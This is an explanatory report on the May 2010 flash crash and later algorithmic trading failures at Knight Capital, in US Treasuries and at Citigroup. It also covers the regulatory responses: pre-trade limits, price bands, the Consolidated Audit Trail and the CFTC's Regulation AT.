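On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US share and futures prices fell 5 to 6 percent in a few minutes and then recovered almost as quickly. The Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points at its lowest and closed down 348. In a survey that June, over 80 percent of US retail financial advisers mainly blamed "overreliance on computer systems and high-frequency trading", according to slides by Kirilenko and colleagues. Regulators instead traced the start of the crash to an execution algorithm selling futures for a mutual fund company, a kind of program that estimates of high-frequency trading (HFT) did not cover.

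### An order with no price limit

The company was Waddell & Reed, of Kansas, which wanted to sell 75,000 E-minis worth about $4.1 billion. Barr (2010) named it eight days after the crash in *Last week's flash crash catalyzed by one firm?* and reported its explanation that it was hedging the shares it owned against a fall in prices.

The final report by CFTC and SEC staff, summarized in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), lists three ways a customer can carry out a large order: through an intermediary, by hand, or with an algorithm. Waddell & Reed chose an algorithm and set it to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time.

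Traders had made only two other single-day sales of that size in the E-mini in the previous 12 months, and one of them was by the same company. For that earlier sale, the company entered some orders by hand and used several algorithms that took account of price, time and volume. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours, compared with about 20 minutes for the same number on May 6.

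Nobody chose the speed of the sale, which depended on market volume. On the three previous days, the E-mini traded an average of about 99 contracts a second, or 5,900 a minute, according to Kirilenko and colleagues. At 9 percent of that volume, or about 530 contracts a minute, the sale would have taken some two hours and 20 minutes. It took 20 minutes on May 6 because the market was trading about seven times as fast as usual.

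The program also added to the volume it was following. Suppose other traders exchange 10,000 contracts a minute. The program sells 900, total volume rises to 10,900, and in the next minute the program sells 981. Its sales soon level off at about 989 a minute. But intermediaries who buy from the program don't want to keep the contracts. If each contract is resold five times within the minute, the first 900 sales add 5,400 to volume, and the program's next target is 1,386. Its sales then level off at almost 2,000 a minute.

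In general, if others trade *X* contracts a minute and each contract from the program is resold *r* times, total volume settles at:

*X* ÷ [1 − 0.09 × (1 + *r*)]

At slightly more than ten resales per contract, the denominator reaches zero. Volume then never settles, and the program sells faster and faster until it has nothing left to sell. This is a simplification, since real traders don't resell at a constant rate, but Kyle's *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* describes the same effect on May 6. A burst of reselling among HFT firms sped up the sale and probably increased its temporary effect on the price.

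A price limit would have broken this loop, because the program would have stopped selling once the market fell below the limit. Each point on the index was worth $3.75 million across 75,000 contracts, so a limit 20 points below the starting price would also have capped the loss against that price at $75 million. But part of the company's shareholding would have stayed unhedged on a day when the company was worried about a fall.

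It isn't clear who controlled the algorithm's settings. Flood reported in *Flash Crash Report Points Finger at Wrong Source of Big Trade* that Waddell & Reed could not trade directly on CME, so the algorithm belonged to its broker, Barclays Capital. The official report did not mention a broker. The TRADE's *Mixed signals on 6 May* pointed out that a fund and its broker would both normally have staff watching a trade like this, and asked why nobody had intervened. Waddell & Reed replied only that the events went beyond the actions of any one participant.

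### From 2:32 to 3:08 p.m.

Investors were already nervous that day about European government debt. By 2:30 p.m. Eastern time, the value of buy orders waiting in the E-mini's order book had fallen to $2.65 billion, from nearly $6 billion in the early morning. When the fund began selling, its order was therefore larger than all the waiting buy orders combined.

| Eastern time | What happened |
|---|---|
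| 2:32 | The fund's program starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The E-mini falls about 3 percent; HFT accounts, which have been buying, become net sellers |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | The E-mini falls another 1.7 percent in 15 seconds |
| 2:45:28 | CME's system halts E-mini trading, with fewer than 1,050 contracts of buy orders left |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price steadies |
| About 2:45 to 3:00 | Some individual shares trade at absurd prices |
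| About 2:51 | The fund's program finishes |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is back near its level before the fall |

HFT firms and other intermediaries probably bought the first contracts that the fund's program sold. The HFT accounts built up a combined position of about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. During those minutes they were competing with the program for buyers.

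Other large sellers were active besides the fund. From 2:32 to 2:45, fundamental sellers, the accounts with large net sales for the day, sold over 80,000 contracts net, while fundamental buyers took only about 50,000. The fund's program accounted for some 35,000 of the sales, and other fundamental sellers for at least 45,000. The group sold at about 15 times its level in the same minutes of the previous three days. Without the fund, it would still have sold at more than eight times that level, assuming the others would have sold as much anyway.

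In the last 15 seconds before the halt, HFT accounts traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49 percent of all volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. They were mostly passing the same contracts to each other. Buy orders in the book had fallen to about $58 million, less than 1 percent of the morning's level, but the high volume made the market look unusually easy to sell in. Volume was the only measure of the market that the fund's program used.

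#### The five-second halt

CME's Stop Logic, an automatic trading halt, is meant to prevent chain reactions among stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level. Each sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next one. If CME's system calculates that the waiting stop orders would move the E-mini's price by more than 6 index points, it stops trading for five seconds. Traders can still add, change and cancel orders during the halt, and an auction then sets the price at which trading restarts. The system had already halted trading this way several times during the financial crisis in fall 2008.

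During the five-second halt on May 6, selling pressure eased and buyers returned. The fund's program still had about 40,000 contracts to sell, and it sold them in less than six minutes, more than twice as fast as before the halt. Prices rose anyway, so the program's selling can't have been enough by itself to push the market down, and the number of buyers must also have mattered.

The official report credits the halt with giving people and programs time to readjust. *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) offers another possible explanation for the recovery. During the fall, reports of trades in SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 and trades like a share, reached the market with increasing delays. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the system started to label these reports as late, and the recovery began immediately afterwards. Traders may have withdrawn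 because the data looked wrong and returned when they knew why. The paper describes this idea as preliminary, and the halt and the relabeling happened too close together to separate their effects by timing alone.

### High volume, small positions

Kirilenko and colleagues classified about 15 accounts as high-frequency traders, based on their trading volume and positions. This group made up an average of 34.22 percent of E-mini volume on May 3 to 5 and 28.57 percent on May 6. But total volume on May 6 was more than double the average of the previous three days, so despite its smaller share, the group traded at least two-thirds more contracts than usual.

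Over the four days, the HFT accounts together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the slower intermediaries, the Market Makers, never held more than 1,500. HFT firms did a third of the trading, but 4,000 contracts is about 5 percent of the fund's order, so their share of trading was a poor guide to how much of a large sale they would absorb. From 2:41 to 2:44 HFT accounts traded nearly 140,000 contracts, which they could do only by reselling almost everything they bought.

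Market share estimates could not show how small the busiest firms' positions were, because rapid reselling inflates volume. Measuring how much risk those firms would carry meant adding up each account's purchases and sales minute by minute, which requires an audit trail.

A count of all automated trading, unlike an estimate of HFT, would have included the fund's program, but only as an ordinary sale of about 3 percent of an average day's E-mini volume. The count would have been the same if the company's algorithm had sold the 75,000 contracts over five hours with a price limit. The sale was dangerous because it combined a volume target, no price limit and a thin market. The target and the lack of a price limit would have been visible in the company's instructions, and the thin market in the order book.

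Message counts would not have helped much either. Aldrich and colleagues compared May 6 with August 9, 2011, when CME handled more messages than on any previous day. Prices followed a similar path on the two afternoons, apart from the sudden fall and rebound on May 6. Message traffic was high during the flash crash, but less extreme than at its peak on August 9.

### Accenture for one cent

The fall spread to shares through arbitrage, as it had in 1987. Traders bought the falling E-mini and sold SPY or baskets of the underlying shares. The E-mini and SPY each fell about 3 percent between 2:41 and 2:44.

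At about 2:45 a separate problem began in individual shares. Many intermediaries' programs were designed to pause when prices moved too far. Each firm's staff then had to work out whether the prices were real, whether the firm had reached its risk limits, and whether exchanges would later cancel some of the trades. Some feared a catastrophe that they had not yet heard about. Some firms widened their spreads, some offered to trade fewer shares, and others left the market. A few switched to manual trading but could keep up with only some of the shares they usually traded, because volume had risen almost tenfold.

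Each pause was a sensible limit on what a program could do without a person, and each worked as intended. But so many firms paused at once that many shares had almost nothing left in their order books except stub quotes, which were offers to buy at a cent or sell at $100,000 that intermediaries posted only to meet a formal duty to quote prices. If the best remaining offer to buy a $30 share is one cent, a market order to sell 100 shares brings in $1 instead of $3,000. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49, and at $39.51 by 2:50.

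Many small investors had left stop-loss orders, which added to the selling when falling prices turned them into market orders. Brokerage firms that normally filled such orders from their own inventory began sending most of them to the exchanges, where few buyers remained.

Differences between exchanges may have worsened the crash. The NYSE slowed trading in shares whose prices moved too quickly, while other venues could ignore its slow quotes and keep trading. CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) reports that some market participants thought the NYSE's safeguard drove orders to venues with even fewer buyers, while others thought it attracted buyers who absorbed some of the selling.

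About 86 percent of securities never fell as much as 10 percent below their 2:40 price. But between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at least 60 percent away from the 2:40 price. About 70 percent of the securities that fell at least 60 percent were exchange-traded funds, which, like SPY, usually track an index.

That evening the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, agreed to cancel trades made at prices more than 60 percent away from pre-crash levels. They chose this cutoff after the event. An investor who sold a $30 share for $11 got it back, but one who sold it for $13 did not. Many firms told investigators that uncertainty about cancellations affected their willingness to trade. A firm that bought a share cheaply and sold a matching future could have the share purchase cancelled but still be bound by the futures sale.

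### Twenty minutes of trading, five months of work

The preliminary report appeared on May 18, 12 days after the crash. By then, CFTC staff had examined the ten accounts that bought the most in the E-mini and the ten that sold the most. They had found one that only sold, starting at about 2:32 and finishing by about 2:51, and that made up an average of 9 percent of volume. They could do this quickly because the futures records linked trades to accounts.

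The rest took much longer. The preliminary report says that data collection across markets was "neither standardized nor fully automated", although trading took place in microseconds. It listed six lines of inquiry still open, including stub quotes, stop-loss orders and the link between futures and shares. It found no evidence of a typing error, hacking or terrorism, but could not rule them out completely. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates the final report to September 30, almost five months after the crash.

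The final report relied heavily on interviews to explain why firms had stopped trading shares. Even perfect trade records would not have shown why, because a paused program makes no trades. Investigators needed to know which settings had made the programs pause, and only the firms could tell them.

### Who or what caused it?

According to the official account, the fund's sale triggered the crash in a market that was already under stress, and HFT firms, arbitrage traders and the withdrawal of intermediaries contributed to what followed. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, stressed that "there was no one culprit" (Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*), although many headlines blamed one bad algorithm.

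#### Did HFT firms behave differently?

Kirilenko and colleagues asked whether the HFT accounts changed their behavior when prices collapsed. They first estimated how these accounts' combined position normally moved with the price, second by second, over May 3 to 5:

Δ*y*ₜ = α + φΔ*y*ₜ₋₁ + δ*y*ₜ₋₁ + Σ β*ᵢ*Δ*p*ₜ₋*ᵢ* + εₜ

Here *y* is the combined position, *p* is the price, Δ means the change over one second, and the sum runs from the current second (*i* = 0) back to 20 seconds earlier. The values of β show how much the accounts bought or sold after price changes of different ages. The last term, ε, is what the formula does not explain. Kirilenko and colleagues then let all the coefficients take different values during the fall.

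Only one of the estimates for the HFT firms, the one for the price change four seconds earlier, differed significantly on May 6. The Market Makers' pattern did change. Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that the HFT firms traded on May 6 much as they had on the days before, and state in their slides that these firms did not cause the crash.

Trading behavior can do harm when market conditions change, even if the behavior itself stays the same. On the three ordinary days, HFT accounts did 34 percent of the selling to waiting buyers at the best price. Their share was 55 percent in the last 100 contracts before that price dropped and only 15 percent in the first 100 afterwards. They therefore tended to sell just before the price fell, and they did the same on May 6. Kyle, one of the co-authors, says in his slides that HFT firms softened the fall by buying in the first few minutes and worsened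 it when they sold. He also says their positions were too small either to have caused the crash or to have prevented it.

The official report based part of its E-mini account on an early version of this study, so the study doesn't independently confirm the report. All four authors had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors. The evidence on positions is strong because it covers every account in the market, but data on completed trades can't show who canceled buy orders as prices fell.

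#### Nanex and the fund's algorithm

Nanex, a market-data firm, rejected the official account soon after it appeared. Its founder, Eric Hunsader, told Flood that the program was "a very good algorithm" that clearly took price into account. Nanex described the fund's trades as "practically absent during the torrential sell-off", according to Financial Planning's *Data Firm Blames High-Frequency Traders for Flash Crash*. Hunsader blamed HFT firms for dumping contracts as fast as they could. In Euromoney's *Securities trading*, he said one trader had bought 3,000 of the fund's contracts and sold them all within 50 milliseconds, through ten levels of buy orders.

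The CFTC stood by its description and said it had interviewed both the fund and the broker about the algorithm. Hunsader could still be right about the small orders and the regulators about the overall instruction, because a program can wait for a slightly better price before sending each small order and still have no price at which it must stop the whole sale. The claim about the single trader is harder to check. Kirilenko and colleagues had to combine accounts to protect traders' identities, so their published totals can't show what any one firm did in 50 milliseconds.

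#### The seller's own records

Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen obtained data on the sale from the seller. The brokerage firm Themis Trading quotes the conclusion of an early version of their paper in a blog post, *Who Really Did Cause The Flash Crash?* (2013). The fund's trades did not directly cause any of the steep falls before the halt, but about 300 milliseconds after those trades, others sold heavily and the price dropped sharply. The program followed its volume target but timed some sales to benefit from brief price rises. Menkveld suggested that the crash was "the product of agent interaction" and not the work of any one trader.

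These findings weaken the simple account in which the fund's orders pushed the price down step by step. Because they show that others sold right after the fund did, they also weaken Nanex's view that the fund hardly mattered. Nanex had argued that the fund never sent orders for immediate execution, but Kirilenko and colleagues point out that Menkveld and Yueshen found half of its sell orders were market orders.

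The published version, Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, emphasizes a breakdown of arbitrage between markets, for which it offers "suggestive evidence". If arbitrage traders stop linking the E-mini to SPY, a seller of E-minis can reach only the buyers in that market. Yueshen writes in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that when the price gap was widest, sellers were asking more than 1 percent less for the E-mini than buyers were offering for SPY. Trading programs would normally close such a gap almost immediately. The official account, in which arbitrage carried the fall from futures into shares, can also be right if arbitrage worked at first and then failed.

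The fund that supposedly caused the crash was also one of its biggest victims, because it sold most of its contracts after the breakdown. Yueshen estimates that this cost the fund between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, or roughly 2 to 6 percent of the value of the sale.

#### Was the order big enough?

*Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* (Kyle and Obizhaeva, 2023) estimates how far a sale of this size should move the price. Its formula uses the value of the sale, normal trading volume and normal price swings, and was calibrated on about 400,000 large orders in individual US shares. It predicts a fall of 0.61 percent, while the actual fall was 5.12 percent. A cruder rule, which assumes that selling 1 percent of the market lowers prices by 1 percent, predicts a fall of 0.03 percent.

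The size of the order therefore accounts for only about an eighth of the fall, even on the higher estimate. The formula does not include how fast a trader sells or how fragile the market is. Kyle and Obizhaeva think that unusually fast selling may explain part of the difference. This fits the fund's history, since it had previously sold as many contracts at a fifteenth of the speed or less without causing a crash.

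#### The case against Navinder Sarao

In April 2015, US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from London, of spoofing. Spoofing means placing orders with the intention of canceling them before they trade, in order to mislead others about supply and demand. The authorities alleged that Sarao had repeatedly placed large sell orders some way above the market price, and that this had contributed materially to the flash crash.

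Sarao pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing. On January 28, 2020, a judge in Chicago sentenced him to the four months he had already spent in a British jail, plus a year of home confinement, according to his lawyers, Dechert (2020). Prosecutors had asked for leniency because he had helped identify other market cheats. His plea left open whether his price manipulation had caused the crash. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) says only that his trades "may have contributed" to it.

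Aldrich and colleagues tested the theory with millisecond-level records of the E-mini's order book, which, unlike trade data, include canceled orders. They found a large build-up of sell orders well away from the current price in the hour before the crash, which is consistent with the charges. But on a range of sample days, imbalances that far from the current price had almost no relationship with the price changes that followed. They concluded that Sarao's orders were highly unlikely to have caused the crash and that the official account was consistent with the data.

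It remains possible that some firms' programs were watching that part of the order book and withdrew because of the orders there. Nobody outside the firms knows what the programs active that afternoon were designed to do, and nobody can rerun the afternoon without Sarao or without the fund.

The evidence best supports a version of the official account in which the fund's sale was an important trigger but could not have caused the crash without thin order books, heavy selling by others and the reactions of other firms' programs. The evidence is weaker on whether another large order would have caused a similar fall that day.

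## What did later failures reveal, and what did regulators change?

In November 2010, six months after the flash crash, the SEC adopted a rule requiring brokers to block faulty and oversized orders before they reach the market. The rule had been in force for about a year when Knight Capital, a large broker and trading firm, made unintended trades for 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Knight had earlier paid for the survey in which Angel and colleagues warned about trading without adequate automatic checks.

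### Knight Capital, August 1, 2012

Knight accounted for about 10 percent of all trading in listed US shares, including its customers' trades. The program that failed, a router called SMARS, normally accounted for 1 percent or a little more. It received parent orders from other parts of Knight's system and sent child orders to exchanges and other venues. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the agency's case against the firm, traces the failure back nine years:

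1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a SMARS function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
2. In 2005 Knight moved the part of the code that counted how many shares of a parent order had already traded. Power Peg needed this count in order to stop. Nobody tested it again after the move.
3. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code for an NYSE program for small investors' orders, due to start on August 1. The new code reused the on-off flag that had once activated Power Peg.
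4. A technician did not copy the new code to one of the eight SMARS servers, and nobody checked.

On August 1, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but on the eighth server the flag switched on Power Peg. If a customer wanted 200 shares, that server bought 200 and then kept buying. In total, 212 small customer orders led to over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy in 80 companies, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. In 37 of the stocks, Knight did more than half of the trading and the price moved by more than 10 percent.

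Between 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. After the opening, staff looked for the fault while SMARS was still connected to the market. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those too.

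Knight's eighth server was formally authorized to fill some small orders, but it could trade until somebody disconnected it. Knight's system put the unexplained trades into an account with a $2 million position limit, but nothing linked that limit to the orders going out. The unwanted positions reached $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit. If they grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in the first second, and an automatic cut-off at $100 million would have stopped the trading in about 40 seconds. At the same rate of loss, Knight would have lost about $7 million by then.

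The router's 1 percent of volume reflected customers' usual orders, so it did not indicate this danger. The damage came from orders that no customer had sent.

Knight also had a smaller failure in October 2011. After a weekend test of its backup systems, one desk kept using the test data to generate prices on Monday morning, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system but did not consider whether its other systems could also send bad orders. According to the SEC (2013), Knight settled the first case under the new rule after its 2012 failure by agreeing to pay $12 million and to hire an outside consultant to review its controls. By then it had merged with GETCO, another trading firm.

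### US Treasuries, October 15, 2014

Two years after Knight's failure, which had an obvious source, officials investigated a sudden move in US government bonds, known as Treasuries, and could not find its source. A bond's yield, the annual return to someone who buys it at today's price, falls when the price rises. Between 9:33 and 9:39 a.m., the yield on the 10-year Treasury fell from 2.02 to 1.86 percent, so its price rose by roughly 1.4 percent. By 9:45 the yield was back at 1.99 percent. The only notable news that day, slightly weak retail sales, had come out an hour before.

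Staff from the U.S. Treasury (2015) and four other agencies investigated. The CFTC already received an audit trail for Treasury futures that identified participants by code, but officials had no equivalent record for the bonds themselves, which traded elsewhere. Staff obtained data from CME and from BrokerTec and eSpeed, the two main electronic platforms on which dealers and trading firms traded the newest bonds. They matched firms across the markets and compared October 15 with 16 other days. The report appeared nine months after the event and still did not cover dealers' trades with their customers or several related markets, such as interest-rate swaps.

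More than half the volume came from principal trading firms, which trade their own money almost entirely through programs. The staff avoided the term "high-frequency trading" because they could not define it clearly. These firms' share rose during the 12 minutes, but no single large order or change of position explained the move.

Bank dealers protected themselves by widening their spreads, and for a while offered almost no bonds for sale. The principal trading firms kept their spreads narrow but offered smaller amounts. Some firms switched off automatic pricing and went back to trading manually or by phone. As in the flash crash, high volume obscured how few orders were waiting. Volume during the sharp move was six to ten times normal, but between 9:30 and 9:45 the amount waiting in the order book for the 10-year bond was about a fifth of its usual level for that time of day.

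Nobody had obviously exceeded their authority. Each firm reasonably cut its own risk, but together they made the market more fragile. A complete list of every program's permissions might not have helped much, because the trouble seems to have come from how firms reacted to the same conditions.

The staff recommended a review of the data available to officials and a study of whether firms doing certain kinds of automated trading should have to register. In July 2017 the self-regulator FINRA began requiring its members to report their Treasury trades. Non-member trading firms did not have to report, so the data remained incomplete.

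### Citigroup, May 2, 2022

A trader at Citigroup's London brokerage wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset the risk of a client's trade. The order form had one box for the value in dollars and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units box. Each unit was worth over $7,600, so the order came to $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks.

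The trader checked one field on the screen, which should have shown the order's value. But the data feed behind it was down, and the system used a price of −1 instead. The field showed −58,000,000, close enough to what the trader expected. A window then opened with 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader clicked to override every warning that allowed it. A final window gave the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), from the UK markets regulator, shows what happened to the order at each step:

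| Step | Stopped or sold | Still active |
|---|---|---|
| Order as typed | | $444 billion |
| Blocks the trader could not override | $248 billion stopped | $196 billion |
| Missing data and closed markets | $7 billion stopped | $189 billion |
| Suspensions by the execution system during trading | $163 billion stopped | about $26 billion |
| Sales before the trader cancelled | $1.4 billion sold | $24.6 billion, then cancelled |

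Citigroup's systems therefore kept more than 99 percent of the mistaken order out of the market. The amount that got through was still 24 times the intended sale. An index of European shares outside the UK fell just over 4 percent within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

The execution algorithm worked as designed. It was set to spread the sale over the rest of the day, and this slow pace gave the trader 14 minutes to notice the mistake and cancel. The algorithm in the 2010 crash set its pace by market volume, so it sold faster as trading increased.

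Citigroup's New York desk already had a control that could have prevented such an error. Since 2013 it had blocked baskets of shares whose total value exceeded a limit, set at $4 billion by 2022, but nobody had installed this block in London. London did block individual orders above $2 billion, a limit the FCA judged too high to be effective. Another control suspended trading in a stock after its price moved by a set percentage. Staff had raised that percentage from 5 to 15 during the market turmoil of March 2020, and nobody reviewed it for two years.

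Human monitoring also failed. The team that usually watched such orders had handed over to another desk eight minutes before the trader released this one. As prices fell, the covering desk called around the bank to find out what was happening to the market. A separate monitoring team emailed about the order 20 minutes after the trader canceled it.

A person had approved this order more than once, so requiring approval did little to limit what the system could do. The blocks that the trader could not override limited it far more. The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the Bank of England's supervisor of banks, fined it another £33.9 million, according to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024). 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA, reported that this was the PRA's first penalty under its algorithmic trading rules.

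Within two weeks, Citigroup cut the individual limit to $250 million, returned the price control to 5 percent and gave London a $4 billion basket limit. The basket limit is still almost 70 times what the trader meant to sell, so the smaller limits matter too.

### Limits inside firms

The SEC's market-access rule covers the orders brokers place for themselves and those customers send in a broker's name. A broker must have automatic checks that block orders with an unreasonable price or size, apparent duplicates, and orders that would take the customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital limit. The broker must also review these checks regularly, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule.

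The SEC lets each broker set its own limits. This is reasonable, because a limit that suits a small investor would be too low for an intermediary to operate. But it also lets a firm convince itself that it complies. Knight's compliance staff listed the controls the firm already had, confirmed that they worked and concluded that this satisfied the rule. They did not ask what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. In March 2012, the chief executive signed a certificate without noticing that it mistakenly stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply.

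The Citigroup case is unusually direct evidence that hard limits work. Blocks that the trader could not override stopped $248 billion of orders before they reached an exchange, while the trader dismissed all the other warnings with one click. At Knight, a control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with the orders entering it could have caught the problem almost immediately. Neither case shows how often the market-access rule prevents disasters, because the orders that brokers block rarely become public.

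### Price bands and trading halts

A pre-trade limit restricts one firm or customer, but exchanges can also restrict the price at which anyone may trade. Soon after the flash crash, they began pausing trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved 10 percent within five minutes. The pause began only after someone had traded at a bad price.

In April 2013 the exchanges began replacing these pauses with moving price bands, known as Limit Up-Limit Down. For most large companies, the bands are normally 5 percent above and below the average price over the previous five minutes, and they are wider for smaller companies. If a share with a 5 percent band has averaged $40, nobody may sell it for less than $38 or buy it for more than $42. If the market stays at the edge of a band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

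Under this rule, nobody could have sold Accenture shares for one cent in 2010. It is less clear whether the pauses also calm a market. On August 24, 2015, when share prices fell sharply at the opening, the bands triggered nearly 1,300 pauses in more than 470 securities, most of them exchange-traded funds. Intermediaries that trade a fund compare its price with the prices of the shares the fund holds. Pauses in many of these securities made that comparison difficult, and some funds traded far below the apparent value of their shares.

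The whole US share market also pauses for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent below the previous day's close. This happened on four days in March 2020. Trading resumed in an orderly way each time, but nobody can know how those days would have gone without the pause.

Price bands would have only partly protected Knight. They limit the price of a trade but not how many shares a program may buy, so SMARS could have kept trading every stock whose price stayed inside its band. The bands also don't cover Treasuries. In 2014 the futures market had automatic halts, but the bond platforms did not. That December, CME also introduced new price limits for some interest-rate futures.

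### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The SEC had struggled to explain the flash crash partly because no single set of records covered the US share market. On July 11, 2012, three weeks before Knight's failure, the SEC ordered the exchanges and FINRA to build one. The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) would link each order to a customer and track its creation, routing, changes, cancellation and execution across all markets, according to an SEC notice (2026).

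The older records listed customers and trade times separately, and the CAT would combine them. It would also include orders that customers canceled, which the large-trader rule did not cover. But none of this data shows how much a program was allowed to trade.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 2012 | SEC orders the exchanges and FINRA to build the CAT |
| November 2016 | SEC approves their plan |
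| June 2020 | Brokers begin reporting their orders in shares |
| January 2026 | SEC approves a reduction in customer data |
| March 2026 | SEC approves cost cuts, including shorter storage |
| April 2026 | SEC opens a review of the whole system |
| November 2026 | SEC proposes to take it over |

#### Cost and delay

Brokers first reported data almost eight years after the SEC's order. The exchanges had to agree on a plan with each other and with the SEC, and they replaced their first contractor in 2019. The 2016 estimate of the cost was $55.8 million a year, but the 2025 budget was over $248 million, according to the law firm Katten's *The CAT’s Ninth Life* (2026). The 2026 budget is about $156 million, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Probes Audit Trails* (2026).

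Brokers objected that they had to help pay for a system that the exchanges and FINRA controlled. The trade association SIFMA blames this arrangement for "insular decision making and significant cost overruns" in *It’s Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*. SIFMA represents firms that pay the fees, but its complaint is hard to dismiss because costs were more than four times the estimate.

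Some of the savings come from deleting data that future investigations might need. The company that runs the CAT asked to delete some kinds of data, including data more than three years old. Katten reports that the company expected shorter storage to save $23.5 million to $32 million. The SEC approved shorter storage in March 2026, along with other cuts, according to XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to consolidated audit trail* (2026). The authorities charged Navinder Sarao almost five years after the flash crash. His case concerned futures, which the CAT does not cover, but a similar case in shares might depend on records that had already been deleted.

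#### Privacy

A database of investors' identities and everything they trade would be valuable to hackers. Some critics also object in principle to the government collecting such records on people it does not suspect of wrongdoing. SIFMA lists the protection of sensitive data among its concerns in *The CAT's Out of Sync*.

The SEC accepted part of this argument. Its *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026) reduces the customer information in the system. The plan was to delete customers' names and other personal details or make them inaccessible, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Files Fuzzy Amendment to Financial Audit Trail System* (2025). Investigators can still use a code to follow one customer's orders across brokers, but they have to ask a broker who the customer is. This takes some time, but it is a much smaller obstacle than the one investigators faced in 1987.

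#### A new owner

The review that began in April 2026 covered much more than costs. Katten notes that the SEC asked whether the CAT should exist in its current form. In August, *US SEC's Consolidated Audit Trail faces overhaul, Atkins says* (Roland, 2026) reported that the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, planned to rescind the 2012 rule and change the CAT's funding.

The SEC published its proposal on November 20. The agency would own and run the system with money from Congress, and exchanges and brokers would send it largely the same data as before. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that SIFMA, FINRA, Nasdaq, Cboe and the trading firm Citadel had supported funding from Congress. Nasdaq and Cboe also wanted exchanges to have equal access to the data. The public can comment until January 25, 2027.

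The change would make one agency clearly responsible for the system and its costs. It would also make the records depend on the SEC's annual budget, so a Congress that wanted less supervision of trading could cut funding for the records.

The proposal would require most firms' clocks to be within 50 milliseconds of official time, so two firms' records could disagree by up to 100 milliseconds. That is accurate enough to detect the 300-millisecond delay that Menkveld and Yueshen found in the 2010 trades. But when programs react within a few milliseconds, such clocks could not reliably show which of two firms acted first, though an exchange's own records can show whose order reached it first.

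### Regulation AT

The SEC covered limits and records in separate rules. The CFTC tried to cover both for futures in one set of rules, Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT), which it proposed in December 2015 after asking for ideas in 2013. Firms trading algorithmically for their own accounts through a direct connection to an exchange would have had to register, set pre-trade limits, meet standards for testing and monitoring their programs, and send exchanges an annual report. They would also have had to keep their source code available for inspection.

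Trading firms and exchanges objected to much of this. In comments summarized by the CFTC (2016), they argued that putting limits at the trading firm, its broker and the exchange was redundant and expensive. Some estimated that thousands of people and firms might have to register. They called the annual reports burdensome and of little use. They objected especially strongly to the source-code provision, because a firm's code contains its trading strategies and a competitor who obtained it could copy them.

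The CFTC made several concessions on its proposal in November 2016. In 2020 it withdrew the proposal and adopted three broad principles for exchanges instead. Exchanges must have rules to prevent and reduce disruptions from electronic trading, apply their own pre-trade controls to all electronic orders, and promptly tell the CFTC about significant disruptions.

| | 2015 proposal | 2016 revision | 2020 principles |
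|---|---|---|---|
| Who must apply limits | Trading firm, broker and exchange | Exchange, plus the trading firm or its broker | Exchange |
| Orders covered | Algorithmic | All electronic | All electronic |
| Firms covered by the trading-firm rules | Thousands, by some estimates | About 120 | None |
| Annual duty for trading firms | Report | Certificate | None |
| Access to source code | Ordinary inspection | Subpoena, or a special request approved by the commissioners | No new power |

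Knight's case supports the industry's doubts about inspecting code. The new program worked on seven servers, and an old program on the eighth caused the failure. An inspector who read the new code would probably have found nothing wrong. A general principle is also easier to adapt when technology changes, and exchanges know their own markets better than the CFTC does.

The industry's other arguments have good answers. The CFTC pointed out in 2016 that it had never intended to collect everyone's code routinely. Access to code after an event could have helped in 2010, when investigators had to rely on interviews to learn why programs had paused. Exchanges also earn fees from the firms they are supposed to restrain.

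The most serious weakness of the 2020 principles is that an exchange can't see everything a firm can. When SMARS sent an order for 200 shares, the exchange couldn't tell that the customer's order was already complete, because only Knight could compare the two orders. An exchange can block a single huge order or an abnormal stream of messages, but a firm needs its own limits to catch thousands of ordinary-looking orders that should not exist. Dropping the duty on trading firms was therefore probably a greater loss than dropping easy access to their code.

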